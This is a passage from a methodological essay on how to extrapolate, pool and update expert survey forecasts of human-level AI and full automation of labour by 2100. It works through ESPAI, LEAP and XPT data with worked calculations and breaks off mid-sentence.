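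If the chance that advanced AI never arrives is set at 10%, the same method gives a 71% probability by 2100. At 20% it gives 68%, and at 40% it gives 59%. The effect is smaller than many people would expect because the curve must still fit the respondent's answers for 2033, 2043 and 2063, so it approaches a lower ceiling faster.

A common shortcut is to multiply the 73% by 0.7, which gives 51%. This is wrong if her answers already allow for "never", because it counts the same doubt twice. The error is obvious at a never share of 40%, where the shortcut gives 44% for 2100, less than the 50% she gave for 2063.

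Multiplying is correct only when the answers assume the milestone will arrive eventually. Some people who gave dates may have assumed this. A curve fitted to the median dates for HLMI gives about 98% by 2100, but if the people who gave those dates were leaving out a 30% chance of "never", their real figure would be about 68%. We can't tell from the three dates whether they were.

The survey provides little evidence about how large the never share should be. In 2022 AI Impacts replaced "never" with the latest year that any other respondent had given, and in 2023 it used 100 million years. Grace and colleagues report that the size of the 2023 replacement made no difference to their analysis. This is unsurprising, because very few people wrote "never". The mean answer for a 90% chance of HLMI was about 457,000 years, and four answers of 100 million years among the 875 people in the fixed-probabilities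 group would be enough to produce it.

More than four people may have had such doubts, since some may have given a date anyway. Someone who sees a 5% chance that advanced AI never arrives can answer all three questions honestly without revealing that doubt.

Respondents who gave probabilities had more freedom, but their answers are ambiguous too. Our respondent's hazard falls from 2.5% to 1.7% after 2043. She may think the remaining problems will probably be hard, in which case a curve with a slowly falling hazard is appropriate. Or she may think there is a 38% chance that HLMI is impossible and expect a constant hazard from 2033 onward if it is possible. This second view would match all three of her answers exactly and give 60% for 2100. To find out which view she holds, a survey would have to include a question about the probability that HLMI never arrives.

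### The same method with different questions

So far we have fitted different curves to the same answers. We can also vary the answers, using the medians for each of the four versions of the question and holding the last interval's hazard constant each time. The hazards in the table are for the periods up to the first answer, between the first and second, and between the second and third.

| Question | Median answers | Hazard per year | By 2100 |
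|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, fixed probabilities | 10%, 50%, 90% after 5, 20, 50 years | 2.1%, 3.8%, 5.2% | 98% |
| HLMI, fixed years | 10%, 30%, 50% after 10, 20, 40 years | 1.1%, 2.5%, 1.7% | 73% |
| FAOL, fixed probabilities | 10%, 50%, 90% after 40, 70, 100 years | 0.3%, 1.9%, 5.2% | 66% |
| FAOL, fixed years | 0%, 2%, 10% after 10, 20, 50 years | 0%, 0.2%, 0.3% | 17% |

The calculations for the three new rows are

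HLMI, fixed probabilities: 1 − 0.1 × (0.1/0.5)^(27/30) = 98%

FAOL, fixed probabilities: 1 − 0.5 × (0.1/0.5)^(7/30) = 66%

FAOL, fixed years: 1 − 0.9 × (0.9/0.98)^(27/30) = 17%

The FAOL figure of 66% is higher than the 59% given by a straight line between the same two answers, because a constant hazard puts more of the rise in the early years of the interval.

These figures are only illustrative, because each row combines the medians of three separate sets of answers. Results also depend on whether we use medians or means. With the mean answers to the fixed-years HLMI question (18%, 35% and 55%), the 73% becomes 77%.

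Even so, the choice of question clearly affects the result more than the choice of curve. The five curves for our respondent give 64% to 82%, while the four questions give 17% to 98%. Asking for dates instead of probabilities raises the figure for HLMI by about 25 points. Asking about occupations instead of tasks lowers the figure by 32 points among people who gave dates and 57 points among people who gave probabilities. AI Impacts keeps all the versions in each new wave because it found early on that answers depend on the wording. A forecaster with limited time should decide which answers to trust and how to weight them before choosing between gamma and Weibull curves.

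The 17% is less secure than it looks, though, because the FAOL answers constrain 2100 the least of the four sets. Extending them with a lognormal or a Weibull curve through the last two points, or with a 30% never share, gives results between 16% and 21%, which is much closer agreement than we found for HLMI. The curves agree because they all continue a slow start smoothly.

The people who gave dates for FAOL expected its probability to rise faster after a slow start. Their median answers reach 10% after 40 years, then rise to about 47% over the next 27. If the people who gave probabilities expected a similar rise after their own 10% point in 2073, their figure for 2100 would be about 47% instead of 17%. Part of the gap between the two forms of the FAOL question may therefore come from the extrapolation rather than the respondents. Even when different curves give similar results, the answers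 may not require those results.

### Checking a tail before using it

Extending a curve beyond the last answer requires assuming that the curve is smooth, and making further assumptions about how its hazard changes over time and how probable it is that advanced AI never arrives. This last probability is the hardest to check, for the reasons above, and the best forecasters can do is state the value they chose and show the results for other values.

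A smooth curve is reasonable if a respondent thinks of progress as the work of many groups on many problems, so that no single year matters much. It is a poor fit if she has a particular event in mind. For example, someone who expects a treaty to block AI research until 2080 might give very low probabilities for every date up to 2073 and still consider HLMI likely by 2100. A sudden jump between two of her answers would be a warning sign, but a jump after her last answer would not appear in the survey data.

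One way to test the assumption about the hazard is to hide a respondent's last answer and try to predict it from the other two. For our respondent, keeping the hazard of her second decade constant predicts 58% by 2063, and she gave 50%. The same test on the median dates predicts 85% for HLMI at the point where the answer was 90%, and 72% for FAOL where the answer was again 90%. An error of 18 points over 30 years is a good reason not to extend those FAOL answers much further by this method. (For the fixed-years FAOL answers the test predicts 8% and the answer was 10%, but at such low probabilities it's an easy test to pass.)

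If nothing supports one hazard over another, a range is better than a single number. Halving our respondent's hazard after 2063 gives 63% by 2100, and doubling it gives 86%. This range is wider than the spread between the families without a never share, so that spread understates the uncertainty even for one person.

An analyst should also compare the fitted curve with the original answers, in both percentage points and odds, because an error near 0% or 100% can be small in percentage points and still badly misrepresent what the respondent meant. If the fit is poor, the analyst can refit the curve using log loss or use one that passes through every answer. If the result for 2100 then changes by more than a few points, the original figure depended on the fitting method and should not be reported alone.

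A close fit can also be uninformative. At least 15% of the people who gave probabilities for FAOL put it at 0% even after 50 years, so they must also have given 0% for the two earlier dates. Any curve that stays near zero until 2073 fits these answers almost perfectly, whether it gives 1% or 90% by 2100, so the figure for 2100 for these respondents depends entirely on the analyst's choice of curve.

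## Pooling experts who disagree

Once each respondent has a curve, an analyst has to combine more than a thousand curves into one. Several kinds of average can do this, and their results for 2100 can differ by more than 15 percentage points even when the survey answers are the same.

### Averaging probabilities or averaging dates

Suppose one expert gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2070, and another gives it 30% by 2070 and 50% by 2100. We can combine their forecasts by picking a year and averaging the two probabilities, which gives 60% for 2070. Adamczewski calls this vertical aggregation. The horizontal method is to pick a probability and average the two dates. The experts reach 50% in 2040 and 2100, so the combined curve reaches 50% in 2070. The combined probability of HLMI by 2070 is therefore 60% with the vertical method but 50% with the horizontal one.

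A few very late answers can ruin an average of dates. If 999 people answer 70 years and one writes "never", which AI Impacts records as 100 million years, the mean is about 100,000 years. No early answer can offset this, because the earliest possible date is today. In the 2023 ESPAI, the mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70. A geometric mean of years would reduce the influence of huge values, but Adamczewski found that it has its own numerical and conceptual problems.

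A pooled date can be misleading if it leaves out the people who give no date. In January 2023, eight members of the forecasting group Samotsvety estimated when AGI would arrive, which they defined as a machine passing a demanding test of whether judges can tell it from a well-informed person. The average date for a 90% chance of arrival was 2164, but that covers only the six who gave a date. The other two thought there was only an 80% to 90% chance that AGI would ever arrive, because a catastrophe might come first. If we rank "no date" after every year, the median of all eight is 2225, 61 years later than the average of the six.

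Averaging probabilities avoids this difficulty, because a curve that levels off below 100% can go into the average like any other.

### Mean, median and geometric mean of odds

AI Impacts uses the arithmetic mean of the probabilities for each year. Forecasters also call this a linear pool, especially when they give some people more weight than others. For forecasts of 1% and 10%, the mean is 5.5%. If the lower forecast falls to 0.1%, the mean only falls to 5.05%, although that forecaster now considers the event ten times less likely.

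The geometric mean of odds responds much more strongly. To calculate it, we convert each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiply the odds together, take the nth root for n forecasts, and convert the result back into a probability. For 1% and 10% the pooled odds are

√(1/99 × 1/9) = 0.0335

and the probability is 0.0335/1.0335, or 3.2%. Replacing the 1% with 0.1% lowers it to 1.0%.

The median is the middle forecast. With only two forecasts, the median and the mean are both halfway between them, so the table includes a third forecaster to show how the median and mean differ.

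| Forecasts | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 10% | 5.5% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.1%, 10% | 5.05% | 5.05% | 1.0% |
| 1%, 10%, 40% | 17% | 10% | 8% |
| 1%, 10%, 90% | 34% | 10% | 18% |

A median forecast of 10% stays at 10% whether the highest forecast is 40% or 90%. This is useful if the highest forecast is careless, but it discards information if the forecaster has good reasons for it.

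Adamczewski chose the median because it gives the same result whether one pools probabilities or dates. He believed this was a theorem but had not found a proof. It is easy to show for an odd number of experts. If the median probability for 2100 is at least 70%, more than half of the experts give at least 70% by 2100. These experts' 70% dates are 2100 or earlier, so the median 70% date is also 2100 or earlier. With an even number of experts the two medians can differ, as they do for the two experts in the HLMI example, but in a large sample the two middle curves are usually close together.

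The pooling method matters much less when forecasters agree. Samotsvety's eight forecasts for 2100 run from 67% to 93%. Their mean is 81%, their median is 80% and the geometric mean of their odds gives 82%.

### Answers of 0% and 100%

If forecasts are pooled using the geometric mean of odds, a single answer of 0% makes the pooled probability 0%, even if a thousand other people say 99%, because the method multiplies the odds together and the odds for 0% are zero. A single answer of 100% has infinite odds and makes the result 100%. If a group includes both answers, the result is undefined.

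ESPAI respondents often answer 0% or 100%. More than a quarter of those who estimated the chance that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2073 said 100%. The fitted curves make the problem worse, because in almost any year many of them are indistinguishable from 0 or 1. Rounding also introduces a bias. A computer can store a probability of 10^−18, but it rounds 1 − 10^−18 to exactly 1, so very high probabilities become certainties while equally extreme low ones do not.

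An analyst can avoid this by capping the answers, which statisticians call winsorising. With caps at 10% and 90%, answers below 10% become 10% and answers above 90% become 90%. But the choice of cap can then determine the result. If two experts say 0% and 60%, the geometric mean of odds gives 29% with a lower cap of 10%, 11% with a cap of 1%, and 4% with a cap of 0.1%. Adamczewski explored capping but rejected it for his main result because the choice is so subjective.

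He found informally that the arithmetic mean of the HLMI and FAOL curves is close to the geometric mean of odds when each respondent's probabilities are capped at about 10% and 90%. Using the arithmetic mean is therefore a little like refusing to believe any probability outside that range. He considers this extreme, since half of the respondents had to give dates for probabilities of exactly 10% and 90%.

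Capping is easier to justify if people who answer 100% are overconfident. A commenter in the discussion of *experts ai timelines are longer than you have been told* assumes this, because it would be strange to write 100% and mean about 90%. But someone who believes 99.7% might well round up to 100%, and a 90% cap would considerably understate that person's view.

### Reading the pooled curves at 2100

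Adamczewski gives three dates for each of his pooled curves. We can estimate the value for 2100 by interpolating between the dates on either side of it, assuming a constant hazard.

| Milestone | Pooling method | 20% | 50% | 80% | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 | 77% |
| FAOL | mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 | 46% |
| HLMI and FAOL merged | median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 | 78% |

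The calculations are

HLMI: 1 − 0.5 × (0.2/0.5)^(53/63) = 77%

FAOL: 1 − 0.8 × (0.5/0.8)^(49/59) = 46%

Merged: 1 − 0.5 × (0.2/0.5)^(27/30) = 78%

Grace and colleagues give 2116 as the 50% date for FAOL, six years later than the date from Adamczewski's reconstruction of their method. Using their date lowers the 46% estimate to 44%.

The HLMI curve and the merged curve are within a point of each other at 2100, although their medians are 26 years apart. This is a coincidence, because merging lowers the figure and switching from the mean to the median raises it. Merging the questions with equal weight but keeping the mean would give about 61% for 2100, halfway between 77% and 46%. Adamczewski's 78% is 17 points higher. He also used a different family of curves, but found that this made little difference, so nearly all of the 17 points must come from using the median.

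For 2048 the effect is reversed. The mean of the two questions would be about 35%, while his median is 20%. He found the same pattern for every milestone he plotted. Most people give low probabilities for the early years, but a few high ones pull the mean above the median, while in later years most give high probabilities and the doubters pull the mean down.

Adamczewski rates his confidence that the median is an improvement as "very low" and considers the mean a reasonable choice. For the probability of advanced AI by 2100, the mean is easier to defend. A forecaster who thinks each expert is equally likely to have the right probability should use the average of their probabilities. The median would ignore how strongly the doubters disagree.

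### Two camps on FAOL

The researchers are especially divided about FAOL late in the century. For 2040 and 2060, a large majority of the individual curves give it a very low probability. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%. A majority treat FAOL as almost certain by 2500, though a substantial minority do not. The HLMI answers are also lopsided, but never split into two such distinct groups.

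When experts split into two camps, their average forecast can be one that almost nobody believes. If 47% of respondents gave FAOL a 95% chance by 2100 and the other 53% gave it 3%, the mean would be 46%. That would be a sensible probability for someone who can't tell which camp is right. But it would be wrong to report that researchers think FAOL is about as likely as not, because none of them gave a probability near 50%.

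The median is even harder to use here because it would jump from 3% to 95% if the camps swapped sizes, while the mean would only rise from 46% to 52%. Real opinion is less neatly divided, so the jump would be smaller, but a median is unstable whenever few people are near the middle.

Part of the split probably comes from how the question was asked. The people who gave dates for FAOL had a median 50% date of 2093, so a little more than half of them should be at or above 50% by 2100. Those who gave probabilities had a median of only 10% for 2073, and many of their curves still give it a low probability in 2100. Since AI Impacts assigned the two versions of the question at random, this part of the split can't reflect a real difference in belief. Adamczewski accepts that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" rather than divided.

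People who answered the same form of the question also disagreed widely. Among those who gave dates, the 15th-percentile answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was 20 years and the 85th-percentile answer was 200 years.

Some of this disagreement may come from where people work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Those in academia were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at frontier AI companies. The sample is too small to show how large each group is, and explosive growth is a different question from whether FAOL arrives by 2100. But if researchers are divided about FAOL in the same way, a survey's average will depend on how many people it reaches from each group.

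### Error in the mean and spread of opinion

The 95% confidence interval around AI Impacts' average curve shows only how precisely the average is estimated. Some readers may mistake it for the range that contains 95% of the respondents' forecasts, which would cover almost the entire graph.

The interval would be narrow even if the researchers disagreed completely. The margin of error for a mean is about 1.96 times the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people. Probabilities must lie between 0% and 100%, so their standard deviation can't be more than 50 points. For the 1,714 people who answered the HLMI question, the margin is therefore at most

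1.96 × 50/√1714 = 2.4 points

and it would be that large only if half of them said 0% and half said 100%.

The labels can be misleading too. Samotsvety gives a "95% CI" of 62% to 99% for AGI by 2100, but calculates it from the standard deviation of the individual forecasts, so the range shows how much the forecasters disagree. A rough confidence interval for the group's mean forecast would be 75% to 87%.

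Adamczewski shows the middle half of the individual experts' curves instead of the confidence interval. This range puts the probability of advanced AI between 1% and 60% by 2048, and between 25% and 100% by 2103. Of his changes to the earlier analyses, he is most confident that showing this spread is an improvement.

He also advises against summarising the survey by its 50% date alone. His short version is that experts think automation of all tasks or occupations is unlikely (20%) by 2048 but probable (80%) by 2103. His shortest version is that full automation is most likely to become feasible between those dates. That version is easy to remember but hides the disagreement and the 40% chance that the milestone falls outside the period. For FAOL by 2100, a more informative summary would be that the average probability was about 46%, with many respondents close to 0% and many others close to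 100%.

### Whether to merge HLMI and FAOL

Adamczewski merges the answers to the HLMI and FAOL questions because he sees them as two ways of asking about the same thing. More people answered the HLMI question, so he resamples the FAOL answers to give both questions equal weight. He points out that earlier analysts already merged the answers of people who gave dates with those of people who gave probabilities, although these two sets of answers also differ a lot.

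He is also worried about selective citation. He checked the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2024 preprint by Grace and colleagues. Seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, six of them for HLMI alone and one for both. If authors who cite only one date were equally likely to choose either, the chance that all six would choose HLMI is 1 in 64. The sample is too small to show how common selective citation is, but it matters for 2100 because readers who see only HLMI would get a figure of about 77% and miss the 46% for FAOL.

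Some more recent sources include FAOL. Sarma and colleagues report both dates, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) says that the result depends on how the question is asked, though each still puts HLMI first.

One argument against merging the answers is that the result no longer describes a single event under a single condition. Only the HLMI question assumes undisrupted science, so an adjustment for the risk of war should apply only to the HLMI answers, which can't be separated out of a merged figure. Grace and colleagues also note that participants may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the definitions suggest.

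Equal weights are another weak point. They make sense if we have no idea which question people answered better. A forecaster with a view on whether the list of occupations helped or misled people should weight the FAOL answers accordingly. Merging the two sets of answers improves accuracy only if they are wrong in opposite directions, or if we would otherwise have used only the less accurate set.

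A merged curve is reasonable for a headline, since most readers will remember only one result. Keeping the questions separate is better for further calculations, because merging them hides how much the answers depend on the wording.

### Are the respondents independent?

Even partly shared errors sharply limit what averaging can achieve. If r is the correlation between any two people's errors, a group of n people reduces random error by as much as

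n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent people would. With 1,714 respondents and a correlation of 0.1, this is about 10. Even an unlimited number of respondents could not do better than 1/r, which is also 10.

We can't measure this correlation for 2100, because we don't know the outcome. There is some evidence that ESPAI respondents aren't simply repeating a consensus. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI will arrive. Grace and colleagues report that 44% said "Not much", 46% said "A moderate amount" and 10% said "A lot". Yet when people estimated the chance of HLMI within 40 years, at least 15% put it at 10% or less and at least another 15% put it at 95% or more. Some of them probably didn't realise how unusual their views were, which would be surprising if they had copied their forecasts from each other.

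But people can share errors without knowing each other's answers. AI researchers read many of the same papers and try the same systems. The 2023 survey followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and its 50% date for HLMI was 13 years earlier than the 2022 survey's. If researchers overreacted to those systems, many probably made the same mistake.

Samotsvety's forecasters had even more in common. Most had read or skimmed Joe Carlsmith's report on the risks of power-seeking AI, and the group had discussed it section by section over several weekly meetings. The group also met to discuss its forecasts of when AGI would arrive. Samotsvety warns that members who consider AI important may have been more likely to take part. Discussion can correct mistakes, but it also makes the close agreement among the eight forecasts weaker evidence than if the forecasters had worked separately.

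Independence also affects whether we should average forecasts. Suppose two researchers both start at 50%, and each finds evidence that moves them to 70%. If they found the same evidence, the combined probability should stay at 70%. If they found independent evidence, we should multiply the odds, 7/3 × 7/3, which gives 84%. Averaging can't give 84%, because an average is never higher than the highest forecast. For researchers who learn about AI mostly from the same papers and systems, 70% is probably closer to the right answer.

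## Asking about 2100 directly

Forecasters can avoid fitting and extending curves by asking people directly about 2100. This works best when they ask first how likely the event is before 2100, and then when it would happen if it does happen by then. Someone who doubts that advanced AI will ever arrive can express that doubt in her first answer and still give a sensible date in her second. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about AGI this way in the LEAP wave that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

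### LEAP's forecast for AGI

LEAP's expert panel began in June 2025 with 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people working on AI policy. Twenty of the industry members worked at five leading AI companies, whose staff the ESPAI probably under-represents. LEAP also has 60 superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on short-range forecasting questions. In total, 264 experts and superforecasters completed both the first wave and the 2026 wave.

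LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The comparison uses human performance in 2025, and the system may cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. This is an easier target than HLMI in most respects, because HLMI includes physical work, covers every task and must be cheaper than human workers.

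In a footnote, the institute describes the milestone more briefly as a commercial system that beats "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Top performance is a higher standard than the 90th percentile, so quoting the full definition is safer.

The median expert gave an 80% probability that most LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts give a 25% probability that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also gave a median probability of 80%, with a median year of 2047.

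### Turning conditional dates into ordinary ones

The experts' dates apply only to futures in which the panel agrees before 2100. To get an ordinary probability for a given year, we multiply:

P(by the year) = P(before 2100) × P(by the year, if before 2100)

| Year | If it happens before 2100 | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

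The unconditional 50% date falls between 2050 and 2065. Assuming a constant hazard over those 15 years, it is about 2057. Quoting 2050 as the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not therefore puts the date about seven years too early.

The same mistake does more damage to an extrapolated figure. Suppose an analyst sees only the three dates, takes them as unconditional and holds the last hazard constant. The probability that AGI has not arrived halves between 2050 and 2065, and there are 35 years left, so the result for 2100 is

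1 − 0.25 × 0.5^(35/15) = 95%

instead of the 80% that the experts actually gave.

The figures in the last column are approximate because each is the product of two medians. For example, three experts might give AGI before 2100 probabilities of 50%, 80% and 95%. If AGI does arrive by then, they might give it chances of 50%, 20% and 80%, respectively, of arriving by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the experts' unconditional probabilities for 2050 are 25%, 16% and 76%, with a median of 25%.

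The shortcut would be exact if the experts ranked in the same order on both questions. This is probably close to true, since people who doubt that AGI will arrive this century also tend to expect it late if it does. An analyst who has the individual answers should instead multiply each person's two answers before pooling them. The 80% for 2100 needs no multiplication, so it is the most reliable number in the table.

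### Forecasting what a panel will say

The panelists were forecasting a majority opinion, which could be wrong or late. Let x be the probability that AGI exists by some date, a the chance that the panel agrees if it does, and b the chance that the panel agrees if it does not. Then

P(panel agrees) = x × a + (1 − x) × b

If a is 95% and b is 10%, an answer of 80% for 2100 implies that x is about 82%, so the distinction hardly matters. With the same values, the 20% answer for 2039 implies that x is only about 12%. A panel that is slow to recognise AGI would raise the implied x for early dates, because a would be lower.

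Few current panelists will be alive in 2100, and the institute has planned LEAP's monthly surveys only through 2028. Respondents must therefore imagine a future panel and guess how strictly it will apply the definition.

An earlier LEAP question shows how easily people can confuse forecasts of opinion with forecasts of events. In the first wave, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each description as the best match at the end of that year. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute's white paper on the project, originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress.

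Critics objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A candidate whom pollsters expect to win 55% of the vote may be 90% likely to win the election. Similarly, suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it otherwise. The average share she should expect is

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 20% = 34%

although her probability of rapid progress is 20%. The institute accepted the point and corrected the paper, which now gives 23% as the share of panelists that the average expert expects to choose "rapid". The correction could not repair the answers themselves. One superforecaster on the panel said he had misread the question, and we don't know how many others did.

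The institute asked about votes because the panel's answers can be counted in 2030, which lets it score the forecasts and reward accuracy even if people still disagree about how fast AI has progressed. The 2026 question about AGI keeps this advantage and avoids the confusion, because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree. A panelist who is certain that exactly 60% of the panel will agree should answer 100%.

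A more radical approach, called reciprocal scoring, rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters say now. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* recommends this method, which allows forecasters to be paid long before anyone knows the outcome. However, a forecaster with good evidence that the others don't have earns more by guessing the common view than by reporting her own. This is less of a problem for LEAP's AGI question, since the future panel will have seen whatever systems exist by then.

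### The 2022 tournament

The institute used reciprocal scoring for the long-range questions in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants (80 superforecasters and 89 experts) wrote out their reasons and discussed them in teams. In *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, Hadshar reports two sets of answers relevant to 2100.

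One question was about when "advanced AI" will arrive, meaning a single system that passes four tests. It must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test (in which judges try to expose it as a machine), answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from no more than 100 hours of play. The other was about how likely the philosopher Nick Bostrom is to affirm by a given year that AGI exists.

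| Group | Advanced AI, median (90% interval) | Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2060 (2035–2120) | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 2046 (2029–2097) | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts only | 2046 (2029–2100) | 46% | 87% |

The top of a 90% interval is the date by which the probability reaches 95%, so the experts gave advanced AI about a 95% chance by 2100. For the superforecasters, assuming a constant hazard between 2060 and 2120 gives 89% by 2100. That is 14 points higher than the probability the same group gave to Bostrom affirming that AGI exists. The gap is plausible because a system could pass four fixed tests without persuading Bostrom that it is AGI.

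Only five AI experts answered the question about Bostrom, and only nine gave a date for advanced AI. According to a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, 51% of the experts dropped out of the tournament, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Those who stayed may have been unusually open to arguments about AI.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that after four months of discussion, neither the superforecasters nor the AI experts had materially changed the other side's views. The spread of median dates for advanced AI shrank by 38% among the superforecasters but grew by 35% among the AI experts.

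In the months after the tournament, the institute asked participants about AGI again, without payment or teamwork, and got very different answers. This time AGI meant cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor, or an equally profound transformation. The median superforecaster gave it a 13% chance by 2070, and the median expert gave it 25%. The superforecasters' two earlier answers about Bostrom imply about 50% by 2070, assuming a constant hazard between the two dates. More than twice as many superforecasters answered the later survey as the Bostrom question, but Hadshar shows that those who answered both had given nearly the same forecasts about Bostrom as the full group.

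Some of the later answers contradict each other. About 26% of the superforecasters gave AGI at least an even chance by 2070, yet about 38% agreed or strongly agreed that it would arise within 50 years, that is, by the end of 2072. Their median probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year was 3.8% by 2070 but 3% by 2100, even though the longer period includes the shorter one. Asking directly about 2100 therefore doesn't guarantee a well-considered answer.

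In the XPT, the superforecasters' date for advanced AI was 14 years later than the experts', but by 2026 their conditional date for AGI in LEAP was three years earlier than the experts'. In the next LEAP wave, superforecasters also gave a higher probability than experts (70% against 62%) to a major AI-driven harm by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

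### Percentages and one-in-X answers

The format in which people state a probability can change their answer enormously. Alongside the XPT, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up, it asked people from the same sample to give their answer as "1 in X", after showing them ten examples, including a coin flip (1 in 2) and death by lightning (1 in 300,000). Their median answer was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

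Asking for percentages may draw answers towards the range from 1 to 99, and the list of very rare events may have drawn them towards tiny probabilities. A fairer test would use the same examples with both formats. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that the effect was probably weaker among the tournament's participants, because the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but the institute had not tested it.

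The experiment concerned extinction, not the arrival of AI. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, says that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events. An 80% probability is far from that range, and few people who believe it would write "1 in a million" under any format. The format could matter more for someone who gives AGI a 99% chance by 2100, since a different format could easily turn her 1% of doubt into 1 in 100,000.

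The ESPAI's two question forms are better evidence that question format affects AI dates. Its fixed-years form gave later dates for HLMI, and LEAP used that form to ask about 2100. If the same effect applies that far ahead, asking LEAP's panel for the year when the chance reaches 90% would have produced a figure above 80% for 2100.

### How far the direct answers support the extrapolated ones

The extrapolated figure for HLMI from the 2023 ESPAI was about 77%, close to LEAP's 80%. Samotsvety's eight forecasters, who also gave probabilities for 2100 itself, averaged 81%. The institute got somewhat higher answers when it brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about the danger of AI. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the sceptics put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.1%, while the concerned group put it at 25%. Yet both groups thought AI was likely to exceed human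 cognitive performance in at least 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The sceptics put the probability at 90% and the concerned group at 88%, though Karger notes that the two groups may have pictured different systems. This suggests that people who don't fear advanced AI can also think it likely this century.

These results make it less likely that the ESPAI's figure for HLMI is just an artifact of the fitted curves. Direct answers clustered around 40% would have been a good reason to distrust the extrapolation.

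They are weaker evidence that the right probability is close to 80%. HLMI is harder to achieve than LEAP's AGI in most respects, so if the ESPAI's respondents and LEAP's panelists held the same beliefs, LEAP's figure should be clearly higher. The near-match may mean that LEAP's panelists are more sceptical, or that both groups think physical work will add little delay by 2100. The figures also come from different years, and one is a mean while the other is a median. The direct answers are not fully independent either, since the institute ran LEAP, the XPT and the 22-person project.

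The forecasts also stop agreeing when the question is about replacing human labor. In the survey after the XPT, experts gave 25% by 2070 and superforecasters gave 13%. Both figures are much closer to the ESPAI's median of 10% for FAOL by 2073 than to any of the forecasts for HLMI. LEAP's 80% is therefore not a reason to dismiss the ESPAI's much lower figure for FAOL, about 46% by 2100.

The AGI question may be too strict a test for transformative AI. In the same 2026 wave, LEAP's experts gave an average probability of 35% that by 2040 AI's impact would at least match that of a "technology of the millennium" such as agriculture. Their answers about AGI imply a probability of only a little over 20% that it will exist by then. Unless the panelists were inconsistent, they must think AI could transform society on that scale before most of them would agree that AGI exists.

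## Deciding whether an older estimate still holds

Most estimates for 2100 are a few years old by the time anyone uses them. The 77% for HLMI, for example, comes from answers that researchers gave in October 2023. Anyone who uses it now should correct it for the time that has passed without HLMI and for what people have learned since. It is best to make these corrections separately, because the first is arithmetic and the second takes judgement.

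### Correcting for elapsed time

Let F(t) be the probability that the milestone arrives by year t. If it has not arrived so far, the probability that it will arrive by 2100 is

(F(2100) − F(now)) / (1 − F(now))

The numerator is the probability that the old curve gave to an arrival between now and 2100. The denominator is the probability it gave to everything that can still happen, including an arrival after 2100.

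The 2023 ESPAI curve gives HLMI 10% by 2027 and about 77% by 2100. If 2027 comes without HLMI, the figure for 2100 becomes

(0.77 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 74%

This correction can't raise the figure, because each year that passes leaves one fewer in which HLMI could arrive before 2100. It is small here because the researchers thought HLMI was unlikely to arrive in the first few years. If HLMI had still not arrived by 2047, the figure would drop to 0.27/0.5, or 54%. The correction for FAOL is still close to zero, since the 2023 curve doesn't reach 10% until 2037.

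The median changes more. The old curve gives a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, so if HLMI has not arrived by then, the new median is the year in which that curve reaches 55%, halfway between 10% and 100%. Assuming a constant hazard between the old 50% and 80% dates (2047 and 2110), that year is about 2054. So if researchers had learned nothing else since 2023, their median should have moved about seven years later.

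The result also depends on whether we apply the formula before or after pooling. Suppose one expert gave HLMI a 40% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 98% chance by 2100, while another gave 0% and 60%. Their average is 20% by 2027 and 79% by 2100, which the formula turns into 74%. If we apply the formula to each expert first, we get 97% and 60%, which average 78%. Pooling first gives less weight to the expert who thought HLMI might well have arrived by now. That is reasonable if we think of the two experts as rival theories, one of which has just done better.

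All of this assumes that we know the milestone has not arrived. For HLMI that is clear enough, because it includes all physical work. AGI is more doubtful, since some of the researchers in the Cybernews poll thought it already existed. A forecaster who gives a 20% chance that current systems already meet her definition, and a 74% chance of arrival by 2100 if they don't, should calculate

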